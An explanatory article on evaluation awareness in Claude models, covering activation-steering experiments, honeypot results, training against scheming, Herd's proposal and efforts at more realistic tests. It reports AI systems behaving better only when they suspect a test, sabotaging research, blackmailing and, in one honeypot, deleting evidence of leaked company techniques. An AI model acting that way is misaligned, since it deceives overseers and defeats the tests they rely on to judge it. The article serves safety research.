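To find out whether awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers intervened inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for pairs of contrasting prompts. One prompt in a pair described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the other described it as having a conversation with a user. Subtracting one set of activations from the other gives a direction that roughly stands for "this is a test":

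$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{conversation}}$$

While the model worked through a scenario, the researchers pushed its activations h the opposite way at every token:

$$h' = h - cv$$

The researchers chose the strength c by trial and error, because a push that is too weak has no effect and one that is too strong makes the model produce nonsense. Ten of the 14 directions they tried came from another method, which breaks activations down into features that respond to recognisable subjects, such as fake or suspicious content.

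| Test | Mentions a test, normally | Misbehaves, normally | Misbehaves with awareness suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the generated honeypots, the most effective direction undid most of the improvement over Sonnet 4, but most directions raised misbehaviour to between 1% and 5% or not at all. On research sabotage, suppression undid only a small part of the improvement. Suppression may not have removed all of the model's awareness of being tested, so these figures don't show how a completely unsuspecting model would behave.

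As a control, the researchers steered the model away from ten random features with the same strength. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved, so the disturbance alone did not cause the effect. The researchers could not completely rule out that their directions for test awareness also captured something else, such as ethical considerations.

In one honeypot, the model played an assistant that had passed its company's techniques to students and could delete the evidence during a maintenance window. It normally refused to delete the files and didn't mention a test. When researchers suppressed a test-related direction in its activations, it deleted them. This suggests that an unstated suspicion of being tested contributed to its refusal, though the intervention may also have damaged its reasoning.

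Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. Recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, without any plan to deceive. But a model that needs the reminder could still behave worse in a real situation without one.

### Where the awareness came from

Sonnet 4.5 had trained on near copies of Anthropic's honeypots. The researchers say they don't fully understand how it came to recognise tests, but they expect this is related to expanding safety training to cover behaviours broadly similar to those in the tests. When they searched transcripts from the later stages of training, they found remarks about tests mainly in scenarios where agents faced high-stakes dilemmas. One remark began "This is a test of whether I will" and went on to mention falsifying financial documents.

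The features related to fake or fictional content also became more active on the honeypots as training progressed. An earlier version of the model mentioned tests less often and occasionally misbehaved. Suppressing awareness affected this version more than the final one, and it then sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. This suggests that later training made the model more aware of tests but also improved its behaviour in other ways. These results fit the idea that training scenarios taught the model to recognise tests, but Anthropic did not train a second copy without those scenarios for comparison.

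### Later Claude models

Claude Haiku 4.5, the next model, also mentioned tests in all three families of honeypots. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the part of its system card where Anthropic declines to report the full results. The honeypots were many similar variants of three basic scenarios, so Anthropic expected the model to suspect a test even when it did not mention one.

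Anthropic removed the honeypot-like scenarios from Claude Opus 4.5's training and used conversations in which a user faces the dilemma. The model's *System Card* (2025) reports that this partly worked. An early version mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but by the end of training it mentioned them about as often.

Suppressing Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested did not change misbehaviour in the tests of research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and raised it slightly in the blackmail test. Misbehaviour also rose modestly in the automated audit, but suppressing random features had a similar, weaker effect. The researchers judge that awareness influenced Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but the comparison is rough because they used somewhat different directions and tests for the two models.

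Anthropic suspects that some of the model's remaining awareness of being tested came from training it to think about why a user might be asking something, since one possible reason is to test it. Anthropic did not train the model to stop mentioning tests. That was probably wise, because after such training the model could still suspect a test without saying so.

Evaluation awareness has not gone away in 2026:

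- For Claude Mythos Preview, *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the relevant part of the system card, reports that suppressing awareness made the model more willing to help with misuse. It had little effect on deception or self-preservation, and the model still misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression.
- Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, according to *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on its system card. Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, pointed the other way, but the company believed that result was wrong.
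- For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports significantly more mentions of tests than in earlier models. The model's internal activity appears largely to distinguish tests from real use, but so far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates that model's awareness. It raises concerns that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down, and that the evaluator models come largely from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

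Removing the honeypots from training apparently did not stop later models from recognising tests. More encouragingly, suppressing this awareness seems to change their behaviour less than it changed Sonnet 4.5's.

### Training against scheming

The same doubt applies to other training meant to prevent deception. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of whether a training method called deliberative alignment can reduce scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals. The study was the paper of the month in *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a digest of safety research.

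In deliberative alignment, a model writes responses with written principles in its prompt, and developers then train it to give similar responses without them. Anthropic did much the same when it deleted the extra system-prompt text from its honeypot transcripts. The method gives a model reasons as well as examples, but the model could still learn to apply those reasons only when a scenario looks like a test of honesty. A fall in covert actions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model suspected a test before and after training, and how it behaved when it did and didn't suspect one.

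### Herd's proposal

Seth Herd, who worked for about two decades in a laboratory that modelled the brain with neural networks, proposes generating more scenarios about high-stakes decisions. Developers train models mostly on chats and modest tasks, then have to hope that the good behaviour extends to very different decisions. Herd would train models directly on such decisions, including whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to take power and how to think about their own goals.

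He illustrates the problem with a network that learns to recognise forks. If it has seen forks with three and five tines, it will probably recognise one with four, but it is much less likely to recognise a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table. Using a model trained as a chatbot to make decisions about running the world would be more like the second case.

Herd would vary both the decision and its context. New kinds of decision would cover more of the cases that matter. Varying the setting, details, length and room for reasoning should teach the model that these things are irrelevant. He compares this to the drone that learned to fly in hallways with random textures. The scenarios would make up only a small part of training, to limit the cost.

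He also sees a way it could backfire. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, and a final stage teaches it to conclude that it would never seek power, a model that reasons well might notice the conflict and decide that the final lesson was wrong.

### Objections

In the discussion, one reader pointed out that Anthropic had apparently already tried Herd's proposal with Sonnet 4.5, and that this had increased the model's evaluation awareness. The reader added that the hard part is finding a trustworthy held-out test. Herd had not known about the attempt and agreed that it seemed to have backfired. He suggested that the scenarios were easy to recognise because they were too few and too similar in form. He thought more varied contexts should help, though he was unsure how much.

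The three repetitive families of honeypots support his point about similarity, but Anthropic had generated tens of thousands of training honeypots, so a shortage was probably not the problem. Opus 4.5 is harder for him to explain, because it mentioned tests about as often even though its training included no honeypots. Anthropic's experiment with varied system prompts and unused tools gives some support for varying the context, but the gain was modest.

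Another reader worried that scenarios far from a model's ordinary experience look fake because they are unusual. Changing the setting doesn't solve this, since an offer of control over a power grid is strange in any setting. If unusual situations make a model suspect a test, it would presumably also mistake some real emergencies for tests. One participant thought this was slightly better than a model that can always tell tests from real situations, since a model that wrongly suspects a test might at least behave well. But the participant did not want to rely on that. Anthropic similarly considers it safer for a model to question an outlandish real situation than to play along with something harmful.

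Another objection is that developers need some process that produces good decisions in new situations before they can train on them, so they could use that process directly instead of training another model to imitate it. If the process gives only obvious answers, training on them is feasible but less useful. Herd replied that training is more efficient than running a slow process for every decision. It also builds the behaviour into the model's parameters, where it may be more reliable than in a prompt that a capable model could ignore. Rewriting the advice conversations with the constitution available had a large effect, which supports him because the trained model behaved better without seeing the constitution.

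The last objection was that nobody knows which dimensions to vary. A language model's inputs, unlike a fork, have no obvious list of features, and there are so many possible inputs that covering slightly more of them might require vastly more data. Herd agreed that nobody has a good answer. He thinks models represent abstract qualities such as honesty, but may also represent narrower ones, such as honesty when someone can check. Rewarding honesty in scenarios where a grader always checks could strengthen either one. He concluded that developers should choose a simple aim, such as following instructions, and avoid contradicting it elsewhere in training.

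### More realistic scenarios

A more direct remedy is to make staged scenarios harder to recognise as tests. For the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic added a realism filter, a separate copy of Opus 4.1 that checked each of the auditor's messages before Sonnet 4.5 saw it and could reject those with obviously unrealistic elements. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. However, a model used as a filter may not detect all the clues that the tested model does.

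Developers can also build tests from real usage. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic collected conversations that users had shared as feedback, in which earlier models had gone along with beliefs disconnected from reality. The researchers removed the system prompt and had the new model regenerate 260 of the replies. Apart from the missing system prompt, these conversations have none of the patterns found in generated scenarios, so an improvement on them probably reflects a real change. But such a test covers only failures that have already happened, and real conversations rarely include situations such as an opportunity to blackmail an executive.

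In January 2026, Anthropic released a new version of Petri with 70 new scenarios and further measures to make them realistic. In March it published a study of coding audits that combined generated and real material by giving the auditor access to resources from real deployments. The study measured realism by how easily the audit transcripts could be told apart from real interactions, which lets developers check a generator's realism without waiting for a model to remark on it. The findings for Sonnet 5 a few months later suggest that the problem is far from solved.

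If training scenarios were built from real usage and also included difficult decisions, looking staged would be a less reliable sign that good behaviour will be rewarded.

Observing a model in actual use avoids the problem of staged scenarios. Before releasing Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic let its staff use early versions for programming and had Sonnet 4 review about 10% of the model's actions. The review found no more concerning behaviour than in earlier models, and no sign that the model tried to hide what it did. But ordinary programming seldom gives a model a serious temptation to misbehave, so this is better evidence of how it behaves day to day than of how it would behave in the situations that honeypots imitate.
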